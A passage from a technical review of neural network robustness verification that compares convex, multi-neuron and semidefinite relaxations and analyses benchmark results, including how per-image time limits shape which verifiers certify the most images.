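In the earlier example z = ReLU(x + y), the triangle allows an output of 1 at x = 1, y = −1, and the inequalities z ≤ 1 + x and z ≤ 1 + y lower that limit to 0, the true output. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives the general form of these inequalities for a neuron with any number of inputs, each in its own interval. Together with the triangle's two lower sides, these inequalities describe the tightest convex region containing all possible combinations of the neuron's inputs and output.

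The improvement can grow with the number of inputs. Take a neuron that adds up 100 inputs, each in [−1, 1], and suppose half of them are 1 and half are −1. The sum is 0, in the middle of its range from −100 to 100, and the triangle allows an output of 50. The tightest region has an upper face for every choice of 50 inputs:

z ≤ sum of (1 + xᵢ) over the 50 chosen inputs.

This always holds, because the other 50 inputs add at most 50 to the sum. If we choose the 50 inputs that equal −1, the right-hand side is 0, which is the true output.

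There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 inputs out of 100, so no solver could list all the faces. But a solver can easily find the face that a given point violates most by sorting the inputs and choosing the 50 smallest. The general version of this search takes time proportional to the number of inputs. OptC2V, the more precise of two verifiers built on this idea, solves the usual LP, finds the most violated inequality at each earlier neuron, adds these inequalities and solves again. It does three rounds of this for each neuron it bounds.

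The other verifier, FastC2V, uses no solver. It starts with DeepPoly's linear bounds and works backwards to find the worst input under them, then runs forwards to compute each neuron's value in this relaxed solution. Wherever one of the new inequalities rules out a neuron's value, FastC2V replaces the triangle's upper edge with that inequality. It repeats the backward pass once and keeps the better of the two bounds. In a worked example with two inputs and four neurons, interval arithmetic bounds the output by 4.5, DeepPoly by 4 and FastC2V by 3.83, while the true maximum is 3. The swap can make a bound worse, since an inequality that is tighter at one point may be looser elsewhere.

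### Several neurons together

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, took another route and constrained neurons in the same layer jointly. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each neuron's input can reach 2, but they can't both do so at once, because they add up to 2x₁. The triangles ignore this. If we ask for the largest value of z₁ + z₂, the LP returns 3, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where both neurons have input 1 and each triangle allows an output of 1.5. The true maximum is 2. The joint constraint

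z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁

gives exactly that. It also deals with the bad point of the previous example. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 the second neuron has input 2 and must output at least 2, so the joint constraint leaves nothing for the first neuron.

(The inequalities behind OptC2V reach 2 as well. They include z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which add up to z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.)

The k-ReLU method finds such constraints for any group of k neurons. It first bounds the neurons' inputs and all their sums and differences, using 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, then splits the resulting region into 2ᵏ cases according to the signs of the inputs. For three neurons, this gives 26 inequalities and 8 cases. Every ReLU is linear within a case, so the method can describe each case exactly, compute the convex hull of all the cases and add its faces to the LP. The verifier kPoly combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly and groups the neurons with the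 largest triangles.

On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, the box containing the outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when neurons were relaxed one at a time, 5.1 × 10⁷ when they were relaxed in pairs, and 3.0 × 10⁵ in triples. Because the box has ten dimensions, reductions in width produce much larger reductions in volume. The average width per output (the tenth root of the volume) fell from about 29 to 6 and then to 3.5, so most of the benefit came from moving from single neurons to pairs.

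Computing the convex hulls is the slow part. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) report in *PRIMA* that the standard algorithm needs several minutes for a single group of four ReLUs. Their method computes an approximate hull by adding one neuron's output at a time, and takes less than 50 milliseconds. For groups of three, it was on average 200 times faster than the exact calculation and lost very little precision. They found it best to use the time saved on many small groups instead of a few large ones, so PRIMA uses overlapping triples, with up to 100 times as many groups as before. It also handles smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh, for which the exact calculation can take minutes even with three neurons.

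### Results on shared networks

The three studies used the same published networks, the same radii and the first 1,000 test images, excluding those the network misclassified. Their counts can therefore go in one table. Each entry gives the number of images verified, with the average seconds per image in brackets. The first five networks were trained normally, and the other four with some form of robust training. "5×100" means five hidden layers of 100 neurons.

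| Network | Radius | DeepPoly | FastC2V | LP | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 0.026 | 160 (0.7) | 279 (8.7) | 201 (51) | 429 (137) | 441 (307) | 510 (159) | 842 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 0.026 | 182 (1.4) | 269 (19) | 223 (386) | 384 (759) | 369 (171) | 428 (301) | 820 |
| MNIST 5×200 | 0.015 | 292 (2.4) | 477 (25) | 344 (218) | 601 (403) | 574 (187) | 690 (224) | 901 |
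| MNIST 8×200 | 0.015 | 259 (5.6) | 392 (57) | 307 (2,825) | 528 (3,451) | 506 (464) | 624 (395) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 162 (0.9) | 274 (5.3) | 242 (23) | 436 (55) | 347 (477) | – | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 652 (7.4) | 691 (16) | 743 (25) | 771 (102) | 736 (40) | 775 (11) | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 359 (2.8) | 390 (15) | 373 (38) | 398 (105) | 399 (86) | 446 (13) | 482 |
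| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2/255 | 421 (43) | – | – | – | 459 (346) | 483 (176) | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 243 (12) | – | – | – | 245 (91) | 249 (64) | 290 |

OptC2V verified 1.7 to 2.1 times as many images as the LP verifier on the five normally trained networks. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports that it takes only about 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the plain LP, because the solver can start each new round from the previous solution. That range excludes MNIST ConvBig, where the measured times give a factor of 4.1. So on normally trained networks, someone who already has enough time to run the LP can verify far more images with a modest increase in running time.

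FastC2V's result is more surprising, because more precise verifiers are usually slower. It verified more images than the LP verifier on six of the seven networks where both ran, and it was between 2.5 and 49 times as fast on those six. On the seventh, MNIST ConvBig, the LP verifier verified 743 images and FastC2V 691. This LP verifier solves linear programs for the hidden neurons too, as LP-ALL does, so it is as precise as a single-neuron relaxation can be. FastC2V keeps only two inequalities per neuron while the triangle relaxation has three, but one well-chosen inequality that the triangle lacks can improve precision more than all three of the triangle's inequalities.

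Running times are only comparable within a study, because each group used its own machines, and Müller and colleagues used a graphics processor for the convolutional networks. This difference in hardware may explain much of why PRIMA took 11 seconds on MNIST ConvBig and kPoly took 40. The counts for that network may not be comparable across studies either, since DeepPoly verified 652 images in the OptC2V study and 711 in the study of Singh and colleagues. In the LP and OptC2V runs on convolutional networks, weights below 10⁻⁵ were treated as zero to avoid numerical problems, so those runs verified slightly different networks.

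Joint constraints explain only part of the results in the kPoly and PRIMA columns, because both verifiers also encode some neurons exactly, with the mixed-integer constraints of Tjeng and colleagues. Singh and colleagues isolated the effect of grouping on the first 100 images for MNIST ConvSmall, where they didn't use the exact encoding. kPoly verified 20 images with triangles alone, 35 with joint constraints, and 34 when the groups were chosen at random, so grouping neurons mattered much more than how they were grouped. With triangles alone, kPoly took 9 seconds per image. With joint constraints, it averaged 477 seconds per image over the full test.

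Whether such gains justify the extra running time depends heavily on the network. On MNIST 5×100, replacing DeepPoly with FastC2V adds about 65 seconds of total running time for each extra image verified. Replacing it with kPoly adds about 17 minutes per extra image on the same network, 22 minutes on CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, and more than three hours on the ResNet, where kPoly verified only two more images than DeepPoly.

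More computation doesn't guarantee more precision. Singh and colleagues also tested RefineZono, which improves DeepZ's bounds with linear and mixed-integer programs. On CIFAR-10 ConvBig, it took 592 seconds per image and verified 305 images, while DeepPoly verified 421 in 43 seconds per image. RefineZono probably verified fewer because it started from looser bounds. Tighter relaxations also gain little when a faster method's bounds are already good. Müller and colleagues bounded the error of a network that predicts a car's steering angle, under pixel changes of up to 1/255. PRIMA lowered the certified mean error from 10.35° to 10.17° but took 130 seconds per image, compared with 1.55 for the faster method.

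### Why neither LP nor SDP is always tighter

Semidefinite relaxations are older than the LP study. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the one described earlier, which works with a matrix of products of neuron values. Researchers usually consider it tighter than the LP, but the LP is tighter for a single neuron taken alone.

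For a neuron with input z between l and u, the largest output that the semidefinite relaxation allows is

(z + √((l + u)z − lu)) / 2.

This curve has the same end points as the triangle's upper edge but lies above it between them, unless l = −u, when the two coincide. For l = −1 and u = 2, at z = 0, the triangle allows an output of 0.667 and the SDP allows 0.707. This difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose we want to prove that y − 2z/3 stays below 0.7 for this neuron, where y is the output. The true maximum is 2/3, and the LP finds it exactly. The SDP's bound is 0.708, which is too loose to prove the property.

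With two neurons, the SDP can instead give a tighter bound than the LP. In the example with z₁ and z₂ above, the SDP bounds the sum by 1 + √2, or about 2.41, while the LP gives 3 and the true maximum is 2. The SDP replaces each number with a vector, and the output a neuron can reach depends on the length of its input vector. The squared lengths of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ add up to at most 4, so lengthening one limits the length of the other, a constraint that the LP's two triangles lack.

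The ranking therefore depends on whether a verifier loses more precision through the shape it draws around each neuron or by ignoring how neurons vary together. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that ignoring how neurons vary together loses more in large random networks. They considered a network with d inputs in [−1, 1], m hidden neurons and random weights of +1 or −1, and bounded the sum of all the hidden outputs. The LP's bound is at least md/2, because when all inputs are 0 every triangle still allows an output of d/2. With high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m and d are equal, the LP's bound is looser by a factor that grows like √d. Setting the inputs to random values of ±1 gives a sum of about 0.4m√d on average, so in this case the SDP's bound grows at the same rate as the true maximum.

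Trained networks aren't random, so this theorem only suggests what to expect from them. A verifier can also combine the two relaxations. The triangle's upper edge is a linear constraint, so adding it to the semidefinite program gives a bound that is never looser than the bound from either relaxation alone, given the same intermediate bounds.

### What the SDP certified, and how slowly

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST networks at radius 0.1 on 1,000 images. The table shows the percentage of images each method failed to certify, with the PGD error as a lower limit.

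| Network | PGD error | SDP | LP | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hidden neurons, trained for the gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| 500 hidden neurons, trained for the LP | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| 200, 100 and 50 hidden neurons, PGD training | 9% | 18% | 100% | – |

The SDP performed best on all three networks, including the one that Wong and Kolter had trained to suit the LP. The LP and the gradient bound, an earlier method by Raghunathan and colleagues, each worked well only on the network trained for it.

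Two of the LP's scores need qualification. On the PGD-trained network, its intermediate bounds came from interval arithmetic, so 100% is the score of a weak LP, not of the ceiling. The SDP used the same loose intervals, which makes the comparison fair but leaves open how an LP with better bounds would have done. The 97% is harder to explain. That network has only one hidden layer, so interval arithmetic gives exact intermediate bounds and the LP should match LP-ALL. Yet Salman and colleagues measured a certified error of 60.14% for LP-ALL on what seems to be the same network. One possible cause is that Raghunathan and colleagues define the ball without clipping it to the valid pixel range, which gives the attacker more room. Their PGD error is also higher, at 15% against 11.51%. The SDP is far ahead of the LP whether the LP's error is taken as 97% or 60.14%.

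The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the LP about 5. A general-purpose solver has to store the whole matrix of products, whose size grows with the square of the number of neurons, and this limited the method to small networks. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) removed the memory problem with a first-order solver, which improves the bound by repeated gradient-like steps. The solver works on the dual problem and needs only products of the matrix with vectors, which it computes by running the network forwards and backwards. It never stores the matrix itself, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

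With this solver, verified accuracy rose from 1% to 88% on an MNIST network and from 6% to 40% on a CIFAR-10 network. Neither network was trained to make verification easier, so both are of the kind where the LP ceiling is lowest. But the method remained slow, with a running time that Müller and colleagues put at many hours per image. They left it out of their comparison for that reason and because a branch-and-bound verifier had already outperformed it.

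### Joint constraints for a few neurons only

The most recent proposal, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (May 2026), aims to keep most of the benefit of joint constraints with a fraction of the computation. Its verifier relaxes nearly every neuron separately and writes joint constraints for just two or three neurons in a single layer. It scores each unstable neuron by the width of the output range that the linear bounds still allow when the neuron is fixed to one of its linear pieces. It then picks the layer with the highest total score and the highest-scoring neurons within it. Two neurons give 4 combinations to bound, and three give 20. For each combination, the verifier computes a bound in every sign case, keeps the loosest, and passes the resulting constraints to an LP solver. It repeats the procedure up to ten times.

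The experiments measured how much this helps Marabou, a complete verifier, which ran the procedure once at the start and then used DeepPoly as usual. The tests consisted of 344 robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, and each question had a time limit of just under four hours.

| First step in Marabou | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Joint constraints for a few neurons | 301 |
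| The same, with neurons picked at random | 273 |
| DeepPoly only | 202 |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 |

In the last row, constraints on nearly all neurons give tighter bounds, but they took so long to compute that Marabou solved fewer than half as many questions as with DeepPoly alone. However, on one network that includes multiplication and softmax operations, Marabou solved all 36 questions with the full set of constraints, 29 with the partial set and 10 with DeepPoly. It averaged 6,485 seconds per solved question with the full set and 54 with the partial set.

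Random selection achieves 71 of the 99 extra solutions, so the scoring rule matters less than having a few joint constraints, much as random grouping did nearly as well in kPoly. Most of the gain, 65 of the 99, comes from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons. On many easy questions the extra step only added time. Marabou averaged 619 seconds per solved question with the partial constraints and 751 with DeepPoly, but these averages cover different sets of questions, so they aren't a fair comparison of speed. With one round instead of ten, Marabou solved 298 questions, averaging 451 seconds each. The tests didn't include PRIMA or kPoly, so it's unclear whether partial constraints beat the established multi-neuron verifiers or only the version with constraints everywhere.

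### Networks of the authors' own choosing

All these results come from people testing their own methods, and they could have picked networks on which those methods do well. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the k-ReLU paper, raised a version of this objection, saying that the evaluation relied mainly on non-robust networks and that the gain on robust ones was marginal.

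kPoly did gain less on robust networks, where it verified 2 to 40 more images than DeepPoly, compared with 187 to 282 more on normally trained ones. But on the robust networks DeepPoly already verifies most of the images that survive attack, so no method could add many. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between DeepPoly and the attack limit that a method closes. kPoly closes 29% to 46% of it on normal networks and 4% to 33% on robust ones, so the reviewers were right about kPoly. PRIMA closes 39% to 65% on normal networks, and on the robust ones it closes 69% for MNIST ConvBig, 71% for CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 32% for CIFAR-10 ConvBig and 13% for the ResNet. These shares use the DeepPoly counts of Singh and colleagues. The objection still holds for the ResNet but no longer for robust networks in general.

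The measured gain from a tighter relaxation can depend as much on the radius as on the network. For sigmoid and tanh networks, Müller and colleagues deliberately chose radii at which DeepPoly verified fewer than half of the images. PRIMA then verified 14 to 34 more out of 100. At a much smaller radius, DeepPoly would have verified nearly all of them, so PRIMA's gain would have been close to zero.

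Some of the evidence is less open to this objection. All the networks in the shared table except the ResNet came from the group that developed DeepPoly, kPoly and PRIMA. A different group developed OptC2V and FastC2V and tested them on seven of the first group's networks. Its own version of DeepPoly matched the original's counts exactly on five of the seven. It also trained 16 new networks from random starting weights for each of three MNIST architectures, and both of its methods kept their advantage over a range of radii. All 48 networks were trained normally, so this test doesn't cover robust networks. Raghunathan and colleagues went furthest in testing on rivals' networks, since one of their three had been trained by others for a competing verifier.

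None of this addresses the time limit, which Li and colleagues also chose. They allow 60 seconds per image, and only one of kPoly's nine average times, the 40 seconds on MNIST ConvBig, is below that. In their benchmark, k-ReLU and SDP verifiers often score zero.

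## The view that cheap bounds win when time is limited

A tighter relaxation certifies more images only if it finishes in time. Li and colleagues limited each method to 60 seconds per image. On the three largest networks in the benchmark, the LP verifier, the SDP verifiers and k-ReLU certified nothing, while IBP, one of the methods that need the least computation, certified up to 38% of the images. Li and colleagues concluded that complete verifiers are the best choice for small networks and linear relaxations for larger ones, and that SDP verifiers are too slow to be practical. But a method can certify nothing for several reasons, and only some of them concern how tight it is.

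### How the survey sorts the verifiers

*SoK* stands for "systematization of knowledge", and much of the paper classifies verifiers. It first separates complete from incomplete verifiers, then deterministic from probabilistic ones. A probabilistic verifier may certify an unsafe input, but only with a small, known probability such as 0.1%. Those in the survey use randomized smoothing, which certifies a model that combines a network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Because this is a different kind of model, Li and colleagues benchmarked these verifiers separately.

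The complete verifiers use general-purpose solvers, an extended simplex method like Reluplex's, or branch and bound. The deterministic incomplete verifiers are mostly from the families already described, plus Lipschitz verifiers. Lipschitz verifiers bound how fast the margin can change as the input moves, then subtract the largest possible change within the ball from the original margin.

The survey also compares how the families scale. For a network with l layers of w neurons, running time grows as lw² for IBP and as lw³ for linear bound propagation. For complete verifiers, the worst case grows as 2 to the power lw. As a more practical measure, Li and colleagues give the largest image dataset on which anyone had used each family to certify a radius of at least 1/255. LP, SDP and multi-neuron verifiers reach CIFAR-10, IBP and linear bound propagation reach Tiny ImageNet, whose images are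 larger, and only randomized smoothing reaches the full-size images of ImageNet. Li and colleagues see this as a basic trade-off between tightness and scalability.

### Fourteen networks and one minute per image

The benchmark runs on *VeriGauge*, an open toolbox from Secure Learning Lab that uses the original code of each method whose developers had released it. The benchmark's website, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, lists 17 verifiers and gives the run times and average certified radii that the paper leaves out.

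Li and colleagues used seven architectures for CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks, FCNN A, B and C, have two hidden layers of 20 neurons, three of 100 and seven of 1,024, respectively. The convolutional networks, CNN A to D, have two to five convolutional layers. They trained each architecture once with PGD and once with CROWN-IBP, which minimises a loss computed from the CROWN-IBP bounds and so favours weights that suit fast verifiers. Both methods used a radius of 8/255. They then ran every verifier on the same 100 test images at the same radius, using a 24-core processor and one Nvidia T4 graphics card.

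With a limit of 60 seconds per image, each verifier takes at most about 23 hours to run on 14 networks with 100 images each. Li and colleagues estimate that all the verifiers and settings together needed around two and a half months, which is why they didn't try longer limits.

The next table gives certified accuracy (in percent) on five of the PGD-trained networks, with the average seconds per correctly classified image in brackets. WK is Wong and Kolter's dual algorithm, and the benchmark runs AI² as a complete verifier with branch and bound. IBP and CROWN-IBP never averaged more than 0.01 seconds.

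| Verifier | FCNN A | FCNN B | FCNN C | CNN A | CNN B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 50 | 310 | 7,178 | 6,254 | 31,242 |
| MILP | 19 (3.3) | 1 (59) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) |
| AI² | 19 (3.7) | 7 (47) | 0 (60) | 8 (49) | 0 (60) |
| k-ReLU | 15 (10) | 2 (58) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) |
| LP | 15 (1.0) | 6 (51) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) |
| CROWN | 15 (<0.01) | 6 (0.01) | 0 (0.07) | 8 (0.03) | 1 (0.33) |
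| DeepPoly | 15 (0.05) | 6 (0.57) | 0 (60) | 8 (2.0) | 1 (38) |
| Fast-Lin | 15 (0.01) | 4 (0.03) | 0 (1.4) | 3 (1.5) | 0 (12) |
| WK | 15 (0.01) | 4 (0.01) | 0 (0.06) | 3 (0.02) | 0 (0.09) |
| CROWN-IBP | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack limit | 22 | 23 | 19 | 34 | 33 |

On CNN C and CNN D, with 62,474 and 229,898 neurons, no verifier certified a single image after PGD training.

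On CNN A, the verifiers rank as earlier comparisons suggest they would. CROWN and DeepPoly each certify 8% of images, Fast-Lin 3% and IBP none. CROWN's lead over Fast-Lin is the most stable ranking in the benchmark. On the ten networks from FCNN A to CNN B, counting both kinds of training, CROWN never certified fewer images than Fast-Lin, and its average certified radius was 14% to 39% larger. Zhang and colleagues measured increases of 19% to 26% on their own networks.

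The advice to use complete verifiers on small networks also holds up, but here only for very small ones. On FCNN A, the MILP verifier proves four more images robust than any incomplete verifier does, in about three seconds each. On FCNN B, which has only 310 neurons, it nearly always runs out of time.

The advice to use linear relaxations on larger networks has less support in this table, since it rests on eight images for CNN A and one for CNN B. The results at smaller radii on the website are better evidence. At 0.5/255, on normally trained networks, CROWN certified 51% on FCNN C and 52% on CNN B, where the attack limits were 53% and 61%. Fast-Lin certified 45% on CNN C, where the attack limit was 49%. The LP verifier finished none of these three networks. At 2/255, on networks trained with PGD for that radius, CROWN certified only 19% on CNN B, against an attack limit of 52%. Linear relaxations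 can therefore come close to the attack limit on fairly large networks, but only when the perturbations are very small.

### The order after CROWN-IBP training

The same architectures give a very different ranking after CROWN-IBP training.

| Verifier | FCNN A | FCNN B | FCNN C | CNN A | CNN B | CNN C | CNN D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | 27 (1.0) | 25 (3.9) | 0 (59) | 34 (4.6) | 36 (27) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) |
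| AI² | 27 (1.7) | 23 (11) | 22 (37) | 34 (4.3) | 20 (38) | 14 (58) | 0 (60) |
| k-ReLU | 27 (7.7) | 23 (34) | 0 (60) | 32 (33) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) |
| LP | 27 (0.8) | 25 (21) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) |
| CROWN | 27 (<0.01) | 20 (0.01) | 22 (0.04) | 33 (0.03) | 20 (0.46) | 0 (60) | 0 (60) |
| DeepPoly | 27 (0.04) | 20 (0.29) | 22 (25) | 33 (1.0) | 20 (15) | 7 (57) | 0 (60) |
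| Fast-Lin | 25 (0.01) | 18 (0.02) | 19 (1.6) | 26 (1.2) | 15 (10) | 7 (35) | 0 (60) |
| WK | 25 (<0.01) | 18 (0.01) | 19 (0.03) | 26 (0.01) | 15 (0.11) | 7 (0.10) | 5 (5.7) |
| CROWN-IBP | 27 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 31 | 32 | 25 |
| IBP | 27 | 25 | 30 | 34 | 35 | 38 | 28 |
| Attack limit | 28 | 26 | 34 | 34 | 39 | 40 | 31 |

IBP certified nothing on any PGD-trained network, but here it ranks first or ties for first among the incomplete verifiers on all seven networks. On CNN A it reaches the attack limit, so its score there is exact. On CNN B it certifies 35%, compared with 20% for CROWN. CROWN took less than half a second per image on CNN B, so the gap came from its looser bounds rather than a lack of time. CROWN's bounds can be looser because its single lower line may lie below zero where the interval bound does not, and because training has produced weights for which interval bounds lose little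 precision.

CROWN-IBP training doesn't guarantee this reversal. For networks trained and tested at 2/255, IBP leads by only 49% to 45% on CNN B. On the MNIST version of CNN B, CROWN leads 93% to 91% at radius 0.1, but at radius 0.3 IBP certifies 85% and CROWN 7%. IBP's advantage therefore grows with the radius, but the training and test radii change together in these experiments, so one can't tell which matters more.

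Li and colleagues advise people to check a robustly trained network with the verifier that its training targeted. This is better than using CROWN or an LP, but the match need not be exact. Plain IBP certified more images than CROWN-IBP on five of the seven networks and the same number on the other two, even though the networks were trained with the CROWN-IBP loss. The percentages may also be lower than this training can achieve, because Li and colleagues used its default settings. *CTBench*, a later benchmark of certified training, found that careful tuning improved on the published results of almost every algorithm it covered.

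Training also affects whether complete verifiers finish, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to whether they will. The MILP verifier nearly always timed out on the PGD-trained network with 310 neurons. On CNN B, which has about a hundred times as many neurons but was trained with CROWN-IBP, it certified 36%, more than any other verifier.

### Zeros that come from the clock

Of the 238 scores for the 17 verifiers on 14 networks, 144 are zero. For 97 of those, the average run time is 60.00 seconds, so the verifier finished practically no images. The website lists excessive running time as a main cause of the failures, and by this count running time accounts for at least two thirds of them.

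The LP verifier on FCNN C is one of these cases. After CROWN-IBP training, it scores 0% and IBP scores 30%, although in theory the LP is at least as tight as IBP when its bounds on the hidden neurons are at least as good. Li and colleagues note that the LP takes several hours to several days per image on a typical CIFAR-10 network, so one minute is far too short. On FCNN B, where the LP averaged 21 seconds, it certified 25%, the same as IBP and the MILP verifier. IBP does certify more on FCNN C when each image gets one minute, but that is not evidence that the LP's bounds are loose.

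k-ReLU certified 2% on the PGD-trained FCNN B and CROWN certified 6%, again because of the clock. k-ReLU averaged 58 seconds. DeepPoly, on which it builds, needs only 0.57 seconds on this network and also certifies 6%. A program that ran DeepPoly first and used the joint constraints only where DeepPoly failed could hardly have scored less than 6%. On FCNN A, where k-ReLU usually finishes, its average certified radius is 9.3/255, against 8.9/255 for CROWN.

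Neither of the two SDP verifiers in the benchmark certified anything, even on the 50-neuron FCNN A, where they also ran for the full minute. The semidefinite program includes the pixels as well as the neurons, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The matrix of products for FCNN A therefore has more than 3,100 rows and columns, or nearly ten million entries. Most of the difficulty comes from the image, so shrinking the network would hardly help. The benchmark supports the conclusion that these SDP verifiers are too slow for a limit of one minute per image, but it doesn't measure how tight their bounds are.

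The time limit has an even stronger effect on the average certified radius. The benchmark allowed 120 seconds per image for the whole binary search, which starts with the interval from 0 to 0.5, so the first radius it tries is 0.25, or about 64/255, far beyond what these networks can withstand. A slow verifier can spend most of its time on radii that are too large. On the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN B, the MILP verifier has the highest certified accuracy, 36%, but its average radius is only 1.3/255, compared with 18.8/255 for IBP and 8.1/255 for CROWN.

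The radius has an advantage for fast verifiers because it can separate methods that certify the same number of images, as the website points out. On FCNN A with PGD training, Fast-Lin, CROWN, the LP and k-ReLU all certify 15% of images, but their average radii range from 7.8/255 to 9.3/255.

### Same bounds, different programs

Some differences in the benchmark come from the speed of the programs rather than the mathematics of the methods. Fast-Lin and WK compute the same bounds and have the same certified accuracy on 13 of the 14 networks. The exception is the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN D, where Fast-Lin scores 0% after 60 seconds and WK, whose program is faster, scores 5% in 5.7 seconds. On CNN C with the same training, both certify 7%, but Fast-Lin takes 35 seconds per image and WK takes a tenth of a second.

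CROWN and DeepPoly also compute the same bounds, but on the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN C, DeepPoly certifies 7% and CROWN nothing. CROWN's average time rises from 0.46 seconds on CNN B to 60 seconds on CNN C, which has only twice as many neurons. A jump that large looks more like the result of running out of memory than of slow arithmetic. If so, CROWN's four zeros on CNN C and CNN D reflect the limits of one implementation on one graphics card. DeepPoly's 7% is not a fair measure of the bounds either, because DeepPoly averaged 57 seconds and must have timed out on most images.

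On the smallest PGD-trained MNIST network, at radius 0.1, CROWN and DeepPoly certify 47% of the images and the LP only 8%, although in theory the LP should certify at least as many as either of them on the same problem. The LP took 0.43 seconds per image, so it didn't run out of time, and the MILP verifier proved that 70% of the images are robust. The LP program comes from the same code as the benchmark's Fast-Lin, which certified 5%, while CROWN and DeepPoly come from two other sources. A plausible explanation is that the programs allow different perturbations. Most pixels in an MNIST image are completely black, and a verifier that doesn't limit perturbed pixels to the valid range has to allow for pixels darker than black, which roughly doubles the range of each black pixel. CIFAR-10 images have far fewer pixels at the extremes, and the LP and CROWN both certify 15% of them on FCNN A, with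 average radii that differ by only 4%.

Even two programs with identical bounds can report different radii. On the PGD-trained networks from FCNN A to CNN B, WK's average radius is 0.76/255 to 0.89/255 smaller than Fast-Lin's, but after CROWN-IBP training the two agree to three decimals. The search tolerance was 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. With the MNIST tolerance, the search moves in steps of about 2/255 and rounds each radius down by 1/255 on average, compared with about 0.1/255 for the CIFAR-10 tolerance. The gap is close to what we would expect if WK had run with the MNIST tolerance on the PGD-trained networks.

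### A scale of tightness from T1 to T7

Li and colleagues rank methods by tightness from T1 (loosest) to T7 (tightest), using both theorems and experimental results. Their ranking also includes general Lipschitz bounds at T1 and dual methods at T4, the same level as the polyhedra. They note in a footnote that the order from zonotopes to LP assumes equal intermediate bounds.

The next table compares the scale with the measurements. The two FCNN A columns give average certified radii in units of 1/255, since most verifiers finish on that network. The last column gives certified accuracy. FastLip is a Lipschitz verifier, and Fast-Lin represents the zonotopes because its bounds equal those of DeepZ.

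| Level | Verifier | Radius, FCNN A, PGD training | Radius, FCNN A, CROWN-IBP training | Accuracy (%), CNN B, CROWN-IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | FastLip | 6.3 | 18.0 | 0 |
| T2 | IBP | 1.5 | 22.3 | 35 |
| T3 | Fast-Lin | 7.8 | 17.9 | 15 |
| T4 | CROWN | 8.9 | 20.9 | 20 |
| T5 | LP | 8.5 | 21.6 | 0 |
| T6 | SDP | timed out | timed out | 0 |
| T7 | k-ReLU | 9.3 | 22.3 | 0 |
| Complete | MILP | 12.1 | 22.4 | 36 |

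On the PGD-trained network, the scale nearly matches the results. The exceptions are that FastLip is well ahead of IBP, which contradicts the order of T1 and T2, and that the LP is slightly behind CROWN, possibly for the reason just given. After CROWN-IBP training, IBP matches k-ReLU and comes within 1% of the exact radius from the MILP verifier. On CNN B, the verifiers above T4 all score zero because they run out of time, and IBP beats every other incomplete verifier in the table.

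The levels are also broad. The scale puts both WK and CROWN at T4 because WK is a dual method and CROWN is a polyhedral one. But WK's bounds are the same as Fast-Lin's, and on the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN A, WK certifies 26% while CROWN certifies 33%.

The assumption of equal intermediate bounds appears in a footnote, but it affects how verifiers rank. CROWN-IBP differs from CROWN only in using intervals for the hidden layers, and the benchmark runs both from the same code. Using intervals lowers certified accuracy from 8% to 0% on the PGD-trained CNN A, but raises it from 20% to 31% on the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN B. Which intermediate bounds are better depends on the weights, so a fixed scale can't rank verifiers that compute their own. The scale is a reasonable guide for networks without certified training and for people with plenty of time, but it doesn't predict the benchmark's results on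 the other networks.

### How much 100 images can resolve

With a sample of 100 images, a certified accuracy of 8% is compatible with about 4% to 15% on the full test set, and one of 35% with about 26% to 45%. The website gives ordinary accuracy on all the test images, so the sample can be checked against the full set. CNN B with CROWN-IBP training classified 48% of the sample correctly but only 40% of the full set, and FCNN C with the same training classified 39% and 30.3%. IBP's score of 30% on FCNN C must therefore be too high for the full set, since it would mean that nearly every correctly classified image is also provably robust.

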